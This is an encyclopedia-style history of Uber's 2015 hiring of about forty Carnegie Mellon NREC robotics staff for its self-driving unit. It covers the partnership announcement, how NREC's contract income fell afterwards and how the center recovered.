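# Uber's 2015 hiring of Carnegie Mellon robotics staff and the history of Uber ATG

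## NREC, Uber and the partnership of February 2015

In early 2015 Uber, the San Francisco ride-hailing company, set up a self-driving car laboratory in Pittsburgh and hired about forty people for it from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), which builds working robots for government and industry. Uber and Carnegie Mellon (CMU) announced a research partnership on 2 February 2015, while the hiring was under way. The laboratory opened as the Advanced Technologies Center and later became Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG). Over the next five years the group tested cars on public roads, became the subject of a trade-secrets lawsuit against Uber, and had a fatal crash. In December 2020 Uber agreed to pass it to Aurora, a self-driving company whose co-founder Chris Urmson had also worked at CMU.

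Universities often lose staff to companies. NREC was more vulnerable to such losses than most university departments because its income depended on the people who led its projects.

### NREC at the end of 2014

The National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) grew out of 1994 talks between CMU and NASA, led by the CMU roboticist Red Whittaker and his colleague Dave Pahnos. They wanted an organization that would license CMU's federally funded robotics to industry, according to *Robots in the Backyard* (2021), a history that CMU commissioned from the consulting firm Fourth Economy. NASA provided $2.5 million in seed money and promised matching funds for projects with industry. (The figure is $5 million in NREC's own *History of nrec*; neither account explains the difference.) The city and the state helped to find and renovate a century-old steel foundry in Lawrenceville, a working-class neighborhood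 that had been losing residents for decades. NREC opened there in 1996 and took up defense work around 2000.

NREC was formally part of CMU's Robotics Institute, a department of the School of Computer Science. In November 2014 CMU counted more than 800 faculty, staff, students and visitors at the institute, which had 80,000 square feet on the main campus and another 100,000 at NREC. NREC's own staff was much smaller. Weber (2011), in *On Campus*, a column for the trade magazine *Assembly*, put it at 150 engineers, and Popular Science's *Uber Powerful* (September 2015) reported roughly 150 researchers there before Uber arrived. Motherboard, in a 2016 interview with NREC's director, wrote of "100 or so scientists". The lower figure may leave out technicians and support staff. The share of NREC's staff that Uber hired depends on which total is used.

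Weber listed the U.S. Army, the Marine Corps, NASA, Caterpillar, Deere and Shell among the sponsors. Public money dominated the center's budget in the early 2000s, but private money grew quickly after 2005, and by 2014 the center was working for farm-machinery and mining companies as well as the Pentagon. Fourth Economy's profiles include five projects that were under way at the end of 2014. The last was an entry in a disaster-response robot contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

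| Project | Sponsor | Years | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Haulage System | Caterpillar | 2008–2015 | Drives large mining trucks without a human operator |
| Grain Quality and Active Fill Control | Deere | 2001–2015 | Adjusts a combine to the crop; steers a harvester's spout toward empty space in the trailer |
| Sensabot | Shell | 2010–2015 | Inspects oil and gas sites under remote control |
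| Laser Coating Removal System | U.S. Air Force | 2010–2016 | Strips paint from aircraft |
| CHIMP | DARPA Robotics Challenge | 2013–2015 | Opens doors, turns valves and climbs stairs in places too dangerous for people |

Only the mining truck closely resembles a self-driving car. But a driverless truck, a harvester and a combat vehicle all need software that can find obstacles, work out where the machine is and choose a path. Engineers who had written this software for one machine could write it for another.

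NREC also developed its machines further than university laboratories usually do. Engineers often rate a technology on NASA's scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in use). Fourth Economy puts most comparable institutions at levels 1 to 3 and NREC's prototypes well above 3. A company that wanted a product but had no robotics staff would look for people with that experience.

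### How contracts paid for the staff

NREC relied on income from sponsored research, which CMU's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as research and development sponsored by outside agencies and organizations. A project went through roughly these steps.

1. Someone at NREC found a sponsor with a problem and persuaded it that a robot could solve it. Much of this fell to the center's commercialization specialists. The Verge, in a May 2015 article that the blog Tech News Tech Gadgets reposted as *Uber gutted Carnegie Mellon’s top robotics lab* (2018), compared them to the partners in a law firm, since they helped to win the work and also did a good deal of it.
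2. The sponsor agreed to pay for a particular piece of work. In 2011, for example, NREC had a new $1.5 million contract from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers for an unmanned excavator that would clear scrap and unexploded shells from artillery ranges. Among the new projects that Carnegie Mellon University listed in 2016 were two of about $4 million each, both for the Defense Department.
3. A principal investigator, the researcher who answers to the sponsor for the result, led the project with a team of NREC engineers. The sponsor's fees paid their wages.
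4. The team delivered a proof of concept or a prototype, which the sponsor could turn into a product or CMU could license to others. NREC did not manufacture anything in quantity. When the money ran out, the team needed another contract.

The specialists' double role seems to have lasted. Carnegie Mellon University's *Senior Commercialization Specialist* (2024), a job notice from December, lists leading projects as principal investigator and supporting business development among the duties.

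NREC brought in large sums for a university unit. Weber reported that its sponsored research rose from $17 million in 2005 to $25 million in 2010. According to CMU figures in Fortune (2016), projects brought in an average of $27 million a year from fiscal 2011 to 2015. Popular Science estimated a lower $20 million a year. With a staff of 150, CMU's average works out to about $180,000 of contract income per employee a year, which had to cover equipment and overheads as well as pay.

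NREC could not rely on income from old inventions to cover a gap in funding. Fourth Economy puts its license and royalty revenue at a little over $25 million across 25 years, in 2020 dollars, compared with $545 million of direct funding over the same period. NREC therefore depended almost entirely on new contracts, and on the people who could win them and carry out the work.

Herman Herman, who became the center's director in 2015, told Motherboard that if two members of a ten-person team leave, the others can finish the job, but if 90 percent leave, it is hard to continue. The harm therefore depended on who left and from which teams, so the total number of departures is a poor measure of it. If a principal investigator left, the center could lose the project, the fees and the money for the wages of engineers who had no plans to leave.

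A department of tenured professors is better protected because their posts are permanent and the university normally pays at least part of their salaries from tuition, endowment or other general funds. These professors also seek grants. Boris Sofman, a CMU robotics graduate who founded the toy-car company Anki, told Popular Science that the average professor spends half of his or her time on proposals. But a professor who loses a grant still has a job, and if a professor leaves, the department still has students to teach and usually the salary to hire a successor. Steve DiAntonio, NREC's business development director in 2011, told Weber that the center had much in common with "an engineering services company". Like such a company, it could lose much of its business if a competitor hired away its staff.

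### CMU's self-driving cars and Google's earlier hiring

CMU's reputation in self-driving cars came largely from a series of DARPA races. In the first, in 2004, the university's converted Humvee, Sandstorm, drove 7.4 miles of a desert course of about 150 miles, farther than any other entry. The following year, two CMU vehicles finished second and third behind Stanford's. The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, was a harder test of driving because the cars had to cover a 60-mile course without human help while obeying traffic rules and merging with other vehicles. CMU and General Motors won the race and its $2 million prize with a modified Chevrolet Tahoe named Boss. Whittaker led the team and Urmson was its technical lead. NREC did the software engineering that kept the system running for the whole race, but credit for the win belongs to the Robotics Institute more broadly.

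Google hired members of the winning team, including Urmson, who went to lead the self-driving project that later became Waymo. Fourth Economy records that other NREC alumni, including Bryan Salesky, also joined Google. Sebastian Thrun, who founded the Google project, had taught at CMU before moving to Stanford in 2003. These departures had no obvious effect on NREC's accounts, since its sponsored research was higher in 2010 than in 2005, though it could have fallen in a year between.

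People also moved from industry to CMU. Andrew Moore, the dean who spoke for CMU when it announced the Uber partnership, had been a professor there until he became founding director of Google's Pittsburgh office in 2006, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Google VP Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science* (2014). He returned as dean in August 2014. John Bares, Stentz's predecessor as director of NREC, had left in 2010 to start Carnegie Robotics, which at first rented space inside the center. NREC's leaders welcomed such companies and kept working with them. By 2015, CMU had long experience of staff leaving for industry, much of it good.

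### Uber's motive

In a May 2014 interview with the journalist Kara Swisher at the Code Conference in California, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, explained why the company wanted driverless cars. He said Uber was expensive because "you're paying for the other dude in the car". Without the driver, he said, a ride would cost less than owning a car, even on a road trip, and people would stop buying cars. He also said he did not plan to manufacture the vehicles himself. Business Insider reported the remarks in *Uber Is Planning For A World Without Drivers* (2014). Kalanick later called the change a "multi-decade transition" and pointed to 2035 in a tweet that Digital Trends quoted.

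Figures in Stratechery's *Uber 2.0*, a 2015 business analysis, allow a rough check of Kalanick's claim that driverless rides would be cheaper than owning a car. An average American commute by Uber cost about $1.80 a mile, of which 80 percent, or $1.44, went to the driver. A private car cost about $0.50 a mile to run, or $0.73 with the average commuter's parking bill. Removing the driver's share would cut the Uber fare to $0.36, but drivers paid for their own cars and fuel out of that share, and a company with a driverless fleet would have to bear those costs itself. If they came to the same $0.50 a mile, the ride would cost $0.86, less than half the old fare but still more than driving oneself. A taxi in use all day might well cost less per mile than a car that is parked most of the time, so the claim about car ownership is possible on these figures but far from certain. The figures give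 much stronger support to the claim that a driverless service could badly undercut one with drivers.

That second claim was also a threat to Uber. The size of its driver network, 160,000 people at the end of 2014, was its main advantage over competitors, but a rival with driverless cars would not need to recruit drivers. Google had the most advanced self-driving project and was a large investor in Uber. Robohub's *Uber to collaborate with CMU on robocars* (2015) noted that many observers had expected the two companies to work together. At the start of February 2015, however, the press reported that Google was developing its own ride-hailing service. Uber could wait and buy the technology from another company, possibly a competitor, or build it itself. To build it quickly, Uber needed people who had done similar work, and a large share of those outside Google were in Pittsburgh.

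### The announcement of 2 February 2015

Kalanick flew to Pittsburgh to arrange a partnership, according to Motherboard. On 2 February 2015 Carnegie Mellon University (2015) and Uber (2015) published almost identical statements of what they had agreed:

- Uber would create an Advanced Technologies Center in Pittsburgh, "near the CMU campus".
- Its technology leaders would work with CMU faculty, staff and students, on campus and at NREC, mainly on mapping, vehicle safety and autonomy.
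- Uber would pay for faculty chairs and graduate fellowships.
- The two would hold an event in Pittsburgh "in the coming weeks" to start the partnership formally.

Jeff Holden, Uber's chief product officer, told the Associated Press that the company had asked who was best in the world both academically and at getting this kind of technology into use. The AP's article *Uber, Carnegie Mellon partnering on Pittsburgh research lab (Update)* (2015) also quotes Adam Jonas, a car-industry analyst at Morgan Stanley, who had predicted that Uber might run its own driverless fleet in 15 to 20 years. Jonas wrote that the news came up to five years sooner than he expected.

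Neither Uber nor CMU disclosed how much money was involved, how many chairs Uber would fund, how long the partnership would last or who would own their joint inventions. CMU later declined to answer The Verge's questions about the money and the ownership. By the middle of May, Uber and CMU had still not held their promised event. In September, Walters announced for the university that Uber was giving $5.5 million for one chair and three fellowships. The joint research did not follow. In March 2016, Moore told a reporter that the partnership was "just something we haven't gotten around to", according to Fortune.

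Uber and CMU wrote of "local job creation" and of Uber's people working alongside the university's. Their largest omission was that Uber was recruiting the university's people, and they did not discuss what would happen to NREC's contracts if those people left. The new center's location hinted at the recruiting. The statement placed it near the campus, but the Associated Press reported that it would occupy parts of two buildings near NREC, one of them a former chocolate factory. NREC is a ten-minute drive from campus.

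Jalopnik's *Uber Is Opening A Robotics Lab To Start Work On Self-Driving Cars* cited a report by the news site TechCrunch, whose sources said that Uber was hiring more than 50 scientists from CMU and NREC. Robotics 24/7, drawing on the same report, added that Uber had already hired some employees and spent several hundred thousand dollars on engineering workstations for them. On 3 February, Robohub still treated the hiring as a rumor.

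## How Uber hired the NREC staff

### From the first approach to the press reports

By then Uber had been recruiting in Pittsburgh for months. *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from Davies's 2021 history of the self-driving car, traces the search to early 2014, when Kalanick sent Jeff Holden to find a team that could compete with Google's. Holden settled on Pittsburgh and approached John Bares, a former NREC director who then ran Carnegie Robotics. Bares and his colleagues replied that a self-driving car would cost more and take longer than Uber seemed to think, but a series of meetings that fall won them over. Kalanick wanted an in-house team, so he hired Bares and licensed Carnegie Robotics' technology. Davies writes that most of the company's staff went too, while Aupperlee, in *How Uber built self-driving cars in Pittsburgh*, reported only that it lost several employees.

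At the end of 2014, Bares and Holden began talking to people at NREC. The first people left in January 2015. According to a May 2015 article in The Verge, reposted by Tech News Tech Gadgets, a few software developers left first, then an entire team, and eventually the director, Tony Stentz. Most of the NREC staff did not yet know that Uber had moved into the building across their parking lot. One recruit, the CMU professor Drew Bagnell, also started at Uber in January, according to his official Aurora biography.

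Davies writes that about forty people, including Stentz, resigned in February. The accounts are consistent if a few people left in January and the largest group followed a month later. According to Motherboard, Herman Herman became director on 23 February, so Stentz had given up the post within three weeks of the partnership announcement.

Uber began hiring the staff before it announced the partnership, but several later reports reverse the order. Somerville (2016) wrote in the Reuters article *After a year, Carnegie Mellon and Uber research initiative is stalled* that Uber announced the partnership and then hired the staff. A later Robohub article dates the hiring to four months after the announcement, roughly when The Verge's story came out.

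Bloomberg wrote in 2016 that Kalanick had flown to Pittsburgh near the end of 2014 to hire dozens of experts. The blogger John Gruber called that account "a bit of a whitewashing" in Daring Fireball's *Uber to Begin Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (2016). He argued that Uber used its partnership with CMU to identify the university's best engineers and then hired them away. But Uber hardly needed a partnership to identify them, since Bares had run NREC for 13 years.

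TechCrunch first reported the story, shortly before the announcement. Its article, *Uber Opening Robotics Research Facility In Pittsburgh To Build Self-Driving Cars* (Biggs, 2015), cited an unnamed source who said that Uber had "cleaned out" the Robotics Institute. That was an exaggeration, since the institute had more than 500 faculty, technical staff and researchers, according to TribLIVE, the website of the Pittsburgh *Tribune-Review*. Even fifty people would have been less than a tenth of them. The Pittsburgh Business Times also reported some of the departures. The Verge published a much fuller account in May, and The Wall Street Journal followed at the end of the month.

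Some of the people who had left were still working in NREC's building that spring. Uber and CMU had agreed on a "transition period" in which these staff would finish their old projects as part-time CMU employees. Martial Hebert, the director of the Robotics Institute, acknowledged the arrangement to the Pittsburgh Business Times. An NREC insider complained to The Verge that these colleagues had free access to the building and that nobody checked whether they were working for CMU or Uber, or what intellectual property they took. CMU did not respond to the complaint, which came from one unnamed person and is not evidence that anyone took anything.

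### What Uber offered

Money was the most obvious attraction, but the evidence for the amounts is limited. An unnamed NREC researcher told The Wall Street Journal that Uber had offered some scientists bonuses of hundreds of thousands of dollars and double their salaries. Kell (2015), in *This may be Uber’s most controversial move yet*, repeated the bonus claim for Fortune. Davies writes that Uber would "double, maybe triple" salaries. The Journal's researcher spoke only of "some" scientists, so the typical offer may have been much smaller.

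Uber could easily have afforded such bonuses for everyone. Forty bonuses of $300,000 would have cost $12 million, or 1 percent of the $1.2 billion it raised in a single funding round in 2014. For NREC, $12 million was more than two-fifths of its average yearly contract income.

The staff who joined Uber could keep the same commute because its first office, the old chocolate factory, was next door to NREC. In May 2015 the company leased a larger building, a 53,000-square-foot former restaurant-supply store, about a mile down the road.

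Recruits could also expect to keep many of their colleagues. The insider told The Verge that Uber took "whole groups, whole teams of developers", along with the people who found the grants. The leaders were familiar as well. Popular Science reported that Stentz had been NREC's associate director for 13 years before his nearly five as director, so he was Bares's deputy for most or all of Bares's time there. Once a project leader and half a team had accepted, the rest had less reason to stay because the project might not survive. Uber did not want everyone, and The Verge found lingering resentment among people Uber had passed over.

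Uber would also be a single, well-funded sponsor with one long project, and some of NREC's senior people were presumably glad to stop looking for contracts. Bares gave a different reason in *Pittsburgh offers ultimate test for Uber's self-driving Fusions*. He told Aupperlee that about 33,000 people a year died in American car crashes, that human error caused about 94 percent of the crashes, and that making roads safer was "the thing that tugs me".

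Uber offered a plausible way to get a product, not just a prototype, onto those roads. It already had passengers and human drivers in many cities, so it could introduce driverless cars gradually, as the cars could handle more kinds of roads. Davies lists this among the things that persuaded Bares's team.

Uber asked the recruits to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to *Popular Science*. When the *Tribune-Review* contacted a few former employees of the group in 2016, they cited such agreements and declined to comment.

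### How many people left

Published counts range from forty to more than fifty.

| Source | Number | Whom it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Biggs, February 2015 | More than 50 | "Senior scientists" from CMU and NREC |
| The Verge, May 2015 | About 50 | People from CMU, equal to about a third of NREC's staff |
| The Wall Street Journal, May 2015 | 40 | 6 principal investigators and 34 engineers |
| Popular Science, September 2015 | 40 or 50 | NREC researchers, out of roughly 150 |
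| Somerville, March 2016 | 40 | 4 faculty and 36 researchers and technicians |
| Motherboard, 2016 | 40 | NREC scientists, out of "100 or so" |
| Davies, 2021 | About 40 | NREC employees, including the director |

The number hired from NREC alone was probably closer to 40. The Journal and Reuters gave the same total but divided it into different categories. Principal investigator is a project role, not a faculty rank, so two of the Journal's six investigators may not have been faculty. The higher counts may include people from other parts of CMU, or former NREC employees whom Uber hired from Carnegie Robotics. Biggs also wrote while Uber was still hiring, and some of the people his sources had in mind may have turned Uber down.

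The timing of Raffi Krikorian's hiring also supports the lower number. Krikorian, a former Twitter vice president who ran the group's software, started about a month after the center opened and was one of its first fifty hires, according to Aupperlee. He could not have been among the first fifty if Uber had already hired fifty people from NREC, as well as Bares and others from Carnegie Robotics.

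Forty people would be 40 percent of NREC's staff if it numbered 100, but 27 percent if it numbered 150. Fifty would be half of a staff of 100 and a third of a staff of 150, so The Verge's "third" implies a staff of about 150. Motherboard's figures are inconsistent, since the same article reports that Uber took "a third" of the top scientists and 40 out of 100.

Herman told Motherboard in 2016 that steady hiring had brought NREC to about 115 people. If the center had started with 150 and lost forty, it would have added only five in more than a year. If it had started with 100, it would have had to nearly double from sixty. Neither number fits "steady" hiring very well, though other people may have left in the meantime. A starting staff of around 125 would fit better, and the forty who left would be roughly a third of it. That is a guess, but it is consistent with the "more than 100" in TribLIVE's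 *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center*.

NREC lost a much larger share of the people who brought in its contracts. In May 2015 its website still listed eight commercialization specialists. The Verge found that six of them had gone to Uber and that a seventh, Herman, had become NREC's director.

### Who went, and what they did next

The best-known recruits came by several routes, and some were no longer at NREC when Uber hired them.

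| Person | Before Uber | At Uber and afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Stentz | Director of NREC; there since 1997 | Joined Uber in early 2015; CMU's website lists him as courtesy faculty |
| David Stager | At NREC since 1997 | Lead systems engineer |
| Jean-Sébastien Valois | Senior commercialization specialist at NREC for nearly 12 years | Joined Uber in early 2015, while CMU's website listed him as on leave |
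| John Bares | Director of NREC until 2010, then head of Carnegie Robotics | Head of the Pittsburgh center; returned to Carnegie Robotics in 2017 |
| Eric Meyhofer | Co-founder of Carnegie Robotics | Engineering lead; head of Uber ATG from April 2017 |
| Drew Bagnell | CMU robotics professor | Head of perception; co-founded Aurora |
| Peter Rander | Project leader at NREC | Engineering lead; co-founded Argo AI |
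| Brett Browning | Senior systems scientist at the Robotics Institute and NREC | Worked at the Pittsburgh center; vice president of robotics at Argo AI |

Bares led the staff who came to Uber from NREC, but a count of NREC's losses should leave him out because he had left more than four years before he joined Uber in January 2015. He left Uber in August 2017. Aupperlee reported in *Uber's former self-driving chief still believes in dream of safer roads* that the operation had grown so large that Bares wanted to go back to a small company.

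Bagnell remained a professor at CMU while he worked at Uber. Aurora's biography lists him as a CMU professor from 2004 to 2018 and at Uber from January 2015 to December 2016. He then became Aurora's chief technical officer and is now its chief scientist. Aurora agreed to buy Uber's self-driving group four years after he left it.

Rander probably came straight from NREC. A Carnegie Mellon University announcement describes him as a former project leader there and then an engineering lead at Uber, but gives no dates for either job. He had left Uber by February 2017, when Ford (2017) announced it would invest $1 billion over five years in Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company that Rander and Bryan Salesky had founded. Argo was to develop the self-driving system for a car Ford planned to produce in 2021.

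Salesky had gone from NREC to Google, but Argo's other three senior leaders, Rander, Browning and finance chief Daniel Beaven, had all worked for Uber in Pittsburgh. Beaven had earlier been at Carnegie Robotics. Within about two years of hiring from NREC, Uber was itself losing staff to a new competitor. Steve DiAntonio, by then the head of Carnegie Robotics, had told the *Tribune-Review* in 2016 that he expected Uber's employees to start leaving.

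Stentz's later career is harder to follow. Patent Leaderboard, a website that ranks inventors, credits him with a dozen patents held by Uber and its self-driving unit and one held by an Aurora company. The Aurora patent does not show that he worked at Aurora, because a company that buys another normally acquires its patents.

A paper about CHIMP, NREC's disaster-response robot, shows that some of the recruits had worked closely together. It appeared in March 2015, just after the resignations, and the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute lists thirty authors for it. At least six of them worked for Uber: Stentz, Stager, Valois, Bagnell, Meyhofer and Brian Zajac. Zajac joined Uber's group in 2015 and became its head of hardware in 2017, as Morris (2017) reported.

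People from NREC were soon a minority in the group they had helped to start. In late 2016 the *Tribune-Review* examined the LinkedIn profiles of more than 300 of the group's employees. More than a third had come from technology companies, about 12 percent from universities and other educational nonprofits, and about 10 percent from Pittsburgh robotics organizations, including NREC.

### What the press, Uber and CMU said

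The Verge's headline said that Uber had "gutted" the lab, and Engadget published *Uber poached Carnegie Mellon's robotics lab to make self-driving cars (updated)* (2015) within days. The Wall Street Journal called the hiring a "raid" that had left the center in "a crisis". The Daily Mail described CMU as "decimated". In September, Kokalitcheva (2015) wrote in *Here's why Uber just gave $5.5M to Carnegie Mellon* that Uber had "nearly gutted the university's robotics department", which confuses NREC with the much larger institute around it. Popular Science wrote of "plunder" but rejected the Journal's word "crisis".

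Not everyone in the field thought the hiring was improper, though the words "poached" and "raid" suggest it was. DiAntonio, who had lost employees to Uber, said there was no bad blood. A spokesman for General Motors, which had its own research agreement with CMU, said the company did not control where people chose to work. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Uber’s AI Hub in Pittsburgh Gutted a University Lab*, called taking 40 people out of 100 "rather dramatic" and Uber "somewhat predatory", but he did not think it was bad in itself for academics to move to companies.

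Uber and CMU said very little about the hiring. Neither would speak to TechCrunch on the record in February. In May, CMU referred The Verge to its dean's earlier praise for the partnership, and Uber sent a statement about its new building. Both declined interviews with the *Tribune-Review* in June and instead issued statements that did not deny the hiring. CMU called NREC "one of the premier robotics facilities in the nation", and Holden said that Uber's presence would help attract talent to Pittsburgh.

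People at CMU spoke more frankly. Hebert told the Pittsburgh Business Times that the need to reorganize was "a slightly negative part", but that Uber's arrival showed robotics had matured as an industry. Andrew Moore, the dean, told the Journal that CMU had gone through "a tough period of three weeks" in which it had to work out how its research would continue. A year later, Herman told Reuters he thought Uber had realized the effect of its hiring and wanted to do the right thing by the university. Uber declined to answer Reuters's questions, but a spokeswoman said the company was excited about its "ongoing collaboration with CMU".

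## What the departures did to NREC

### Contracts without leaders

Within about three months of becoming director, Herman gave a presentation on how NREC could rebuild. The Wall Street Journal reported on it at the end of May 2015. According to *Carnegie Mellon Struggles After Uber Poaches Top Robotics Researchers*, Slashdot's summary of that article, NREC had projected $30 million of funding for the year from contracts with the Defense Department and other sponsors, but now expected as little as $17 million.

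The drop came from contracts that NREC lost when the scientists working on them left, presumably because the sponsors did not want replacements or NREC could not provide them. The news site Higher Ed Dive, drawing on the same Journal article, reported a loss of more than $10 million in research funding.

In September 2015 The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote that NREC had $13 million in contracts, plus federal grants, without senior staff to oversee them. It gave no source, and $13 million is exactly the difference between $30 million and $17 million, so this may be the same shortfall the Journal reported. It matters whether the contracts were canceled or only lacked leaders, because the center could still bring in money from the latter if it found new leaders.

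NREC also seemed likely to need significant pay rises to stop more people from leaving. Higher pay would mean charging sponsors more or giving them fewer hours of work for the same money. A few scientists, who aren't included in counts of Uber's hires, left for other Pittsburgh companies because they feared the center might close, according to two people who knew about the departures.

### How far contract income fell

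Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016) includes CMU's own figures, which it gave to Reuters in March 2016. The table compares them with the Journal's.

| Period | Contract income | Kind of figure | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the departures | $30 million | Projection | May 2015 |
| 2015, after the departures | As low as $17 million | Projection | May 2015 |
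| Fiscal 2011–2015 | $27 million a year | Average | March 2016 |
| Fiscal 2016 | $14 million | Projection, with the year under way | March 2016 |
| Fiscal 2017 | $17 million | Projection | March 2016 |

The drop was 43 percent by the Journal's figures and 48 percent by CMU's. The $17 million CMU expected for fiscal 2017 would still have been 37 percent below the earlier average.

The two sets of figures differ partly because they have different starting points. The Journal compared two forecasts for a single year, and $30 million may have been an optimistic forecast or a good year. CMU compared a forecast with a five-year average. That average includes fiscal 2015, whose last few months came after the departures, so NREC's normal income may have been slightly higher than $27 million.

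They also cover different months. The Journal's "this year" could mean the calendar year or CMU's fiscal year, which starts in July. Either calendar 2015 or fiscal 2015 would include some time before most of the staff resigned, and some of those who left were still finishing old projects part-time that spring. Fiscal 2016 began in July 2015, after nearly all of them had gone, so a lower figure for that year is to be expected.

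NREC lost a larger share of its income than of its staff. In March 2016 CMU put the center's staff at about 100. Compared with the highest earlier estimate of 150, it had lost at most about a third of its staff, but about half of its income. On that estimate, contract income per employee fell from roughly $180,000 to $140,000. This is consistent with Uber having hired a large share of the people who won and led the contracts.

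### Uber's gift and the missing joint research

*Carnegie Mellon Receives $5.5M Gift from Uber for Professorship and Graduate Fellowships* (Walters, 2015) announced Uber's gift on 9 September 2015. The $5.5 million was less than half of NREC's shortfall for a single year, and it did not go toward that shortfall. It would fund a robotics chair and three graduate fellowships, but NREC needed projects that would pay its engineers.

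Some CMU faculty saw the gift as an attempt to make amends. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor who directed the university's transportation center, suggested a more practical motive to Reuters. He said Uber had good reason to stay on cordial terms with CMU because the university would be its best source of new employees.

In August 2015, a month before the gift, Thompson wrote in a company blog post, *Driving Innovation in Arizona*, that Uber was "working in partnership" with CMU. But in March 2016 Fortune reported, citing CMU faculty and administrators, that the two had not collaborated on a single project. Herman said that joint work with Uber was not a high priority for NREC and that the gift was "the extent of the relationship at this moment".

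Thompson's post announced a partnership with the University of Arizona that turned out differently. Uber would work with the university's lens designers to improve the images it used for mapping and safety. The gift was much smaller. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Uber would donate $25,000 for scholarships at the College of Optical Sciences, and that Brian McClendon, an Uber vice president, said the company had made no long-term financial commitment. Yet research was under way by March 2016. Thomas Koch, the college's dean, told Reuters that the relationship was based on ongoing, funded research and that Uber had not hired any of the college's staff. He also said that Uber had not made a financial gift, which conflicts with the announced donation unless he considered the scholarships too small to count or Uber had not yet paid.

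Uber probably treated the two universities differently because it needed different things from them. Lens design was one part of a mapping system, and Uber could pay for it by the project. In Pittsburgh it wanted whole teams working full-time on a car. Once it employed those teams, it had little reason to pay NREC for similar work, and NREC had few people left to do it.

In 2019, CMU announced a five-year, $15 million research partnership with Argo AI, according to Fourth Economy. Argo AI was a self-driving company with NREC roots.

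### Recovery under Herman Herman

On a weekday in the spring of 2015, reporters from Popular Science found two engineers at NREC working on CHIMP, a disaster-response robot, while the harvesters, excavators and combat vehicles around them stood unattended. By September, according to their article, the center was filling vacancies, adding positions and looking for new contracts.

CHIMP was one of the top finishers at the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June. Almost every legged robot in the contest fell over, and CHIMP was the only one that got up by itself and completed the course. That fall, NREC and the helicopter maker Sikorsky showed the Army an autonomous helicopter and a self-driving ground vehicle that could survey a contaminated site together. Both projects show that NREC could still deliver work, but they are weaker evidence that it could win new work, because CHIMP, at least, had started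 years before the departures.

Better evidence came in March 2016, when CMU announced four new federal projects worth more than $11 million over three years (Spice, 2016, *NREC Selected for Research Projects Totaling More Than $11 Million*).

| Sponsor | Amount | Purpose | Researchers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $4.2 million | A wheel that turns into a track while the vehicle is moving | Dimi Apostolopoulos, senior systems scientist |
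| Defense Department test center | $4 million | Automated tests that find defects in the software of autonomous machines | Michael Wagner, NREC commercialization specialist; Philip Koopman, CMU engineering professor |
| DARPA, with Sikorsky | $2.4 million | Automation that lets aircraft fly with smaller crews | None |
| Energy Department, with Texas A&M | $1 million | Robots that monitor sorghum bred for fuel | David Wettergreen, CMU robotics professor; Apostolopoulos; Herman |

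Judging by the names, NREC made up for the project leaders it had lost by relying on senior people who had stayed, borrowing professors from elsewhere in CMU, and having its own director work as a co-investigator on the smallest project. If NREC received all the money, the four projects would bring in almost $4 million a year, more than the $3 million rise CMU expected between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2017. But NREC was only a subcontractor on some of the work, and its partners may have taken a share.

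Herman had hired 10 technical staff in the previous six months and expected to add five to 10 more. He regarded turnover as normal and said anyone who worked at NREC for three or four years could "get a job anywhere". The rest of the university replaced its losses faster. Moore said four faculty members were on leave at Uber, but CMU had hired four new faculty in robotics and 13 in related fields. The Robotics Institute had 410 students the previous fall, more than ever.

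Fourth Economy reports that NREC's budget declined after 2015 because of "temporary reductions in capacity" but that revenue and employment reached all-time highs by fiscal 2020. It puts the staff at over 160; another published figure for 2020 is 182, with a budget of $35 million. That budget would be about 30 percent above the 2011–2015 average, or somewhat under 20 percent after inflation. Fourth Economy's history is not independent, because CMU commissioned it and supplied the funding data, and Herman sat on the project's advisory committee. Still, it reports the decline, and CMU's accountants could easily contradict a false claim of record revenue.

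Some of the growth came from companies, which by then were investing more than $10 million a year in NREC. In 2019 the Army also chose CMU to host its Artificial Intelligence Task Force at NREC, under an initial contract worth up to $70 million over five years, though actual spending may have been lower and not all of it would have gone to NREC. The center had disclosed 846 inventions to CMU in 25 years, and 72 percent of those came in the last five, many of them related to self-driving vehicles. Disclosures vary in value, and changes in how carefully staff file them can affect the count, but a center that had lost its research capacity would be unlikely to have produced so many.

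In 2026 the National Robotics Engineering Center's home page lists more than 150 robotics experts, 350 completed projects and $700 million of funded work. Fourth Economy's total for funded work through 2020 was $545 million. The difference averages $25 million to $31 million a year, in the same range as before Uber's arrival, though the totals are rounded and may not treat inflation the same way.

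CMU also expanded its robotics research elsewhere in Pittsburgh in February 2026, when it opened the Robotics Innovation Center, a 150,000-square-foot building where university teams work beside companies. *Inside CMU's Robotics Innovation Center* (2026), an article in the computer science school's magazine, The Link, describes the building as a complement to NREC, which it calls the world's largest robotics research and development organization. NREC cannot be the largest by staff numbers, since it is part of the much larger Robotics Institute.

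### The argument over hiring from universities

NREC's recovery does not settle whether companies harm a field when they hire its academic researchers. Red Whittaker, who had helped found the center, told Popular Science in 2015 that leading researchers were talking about "the threat of a research drought". He said it took him 10 years to train such people and "an instant for them to disappear". NREC's accounts support a milder claim, that the center needed more than two years, and at most about five, to regain its old income.

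Rich Mahoney, director of robotics at the research institute SRI International, was more worried about secrecy. He said that hundreds of talented roboticists in Silicon Valley took no part in the wider robotics community. He thought a company could do something special if it matched such people with the right products, but otherwise it was "just taking these players out of the market". The magazine gave the example of SCHAFT, a Japanese company whose robot dominated the first round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. Google bought SCHAFT in late 2013 and withdrew the robot from the contest in early 2014, and nobody outside the company had seen it since.

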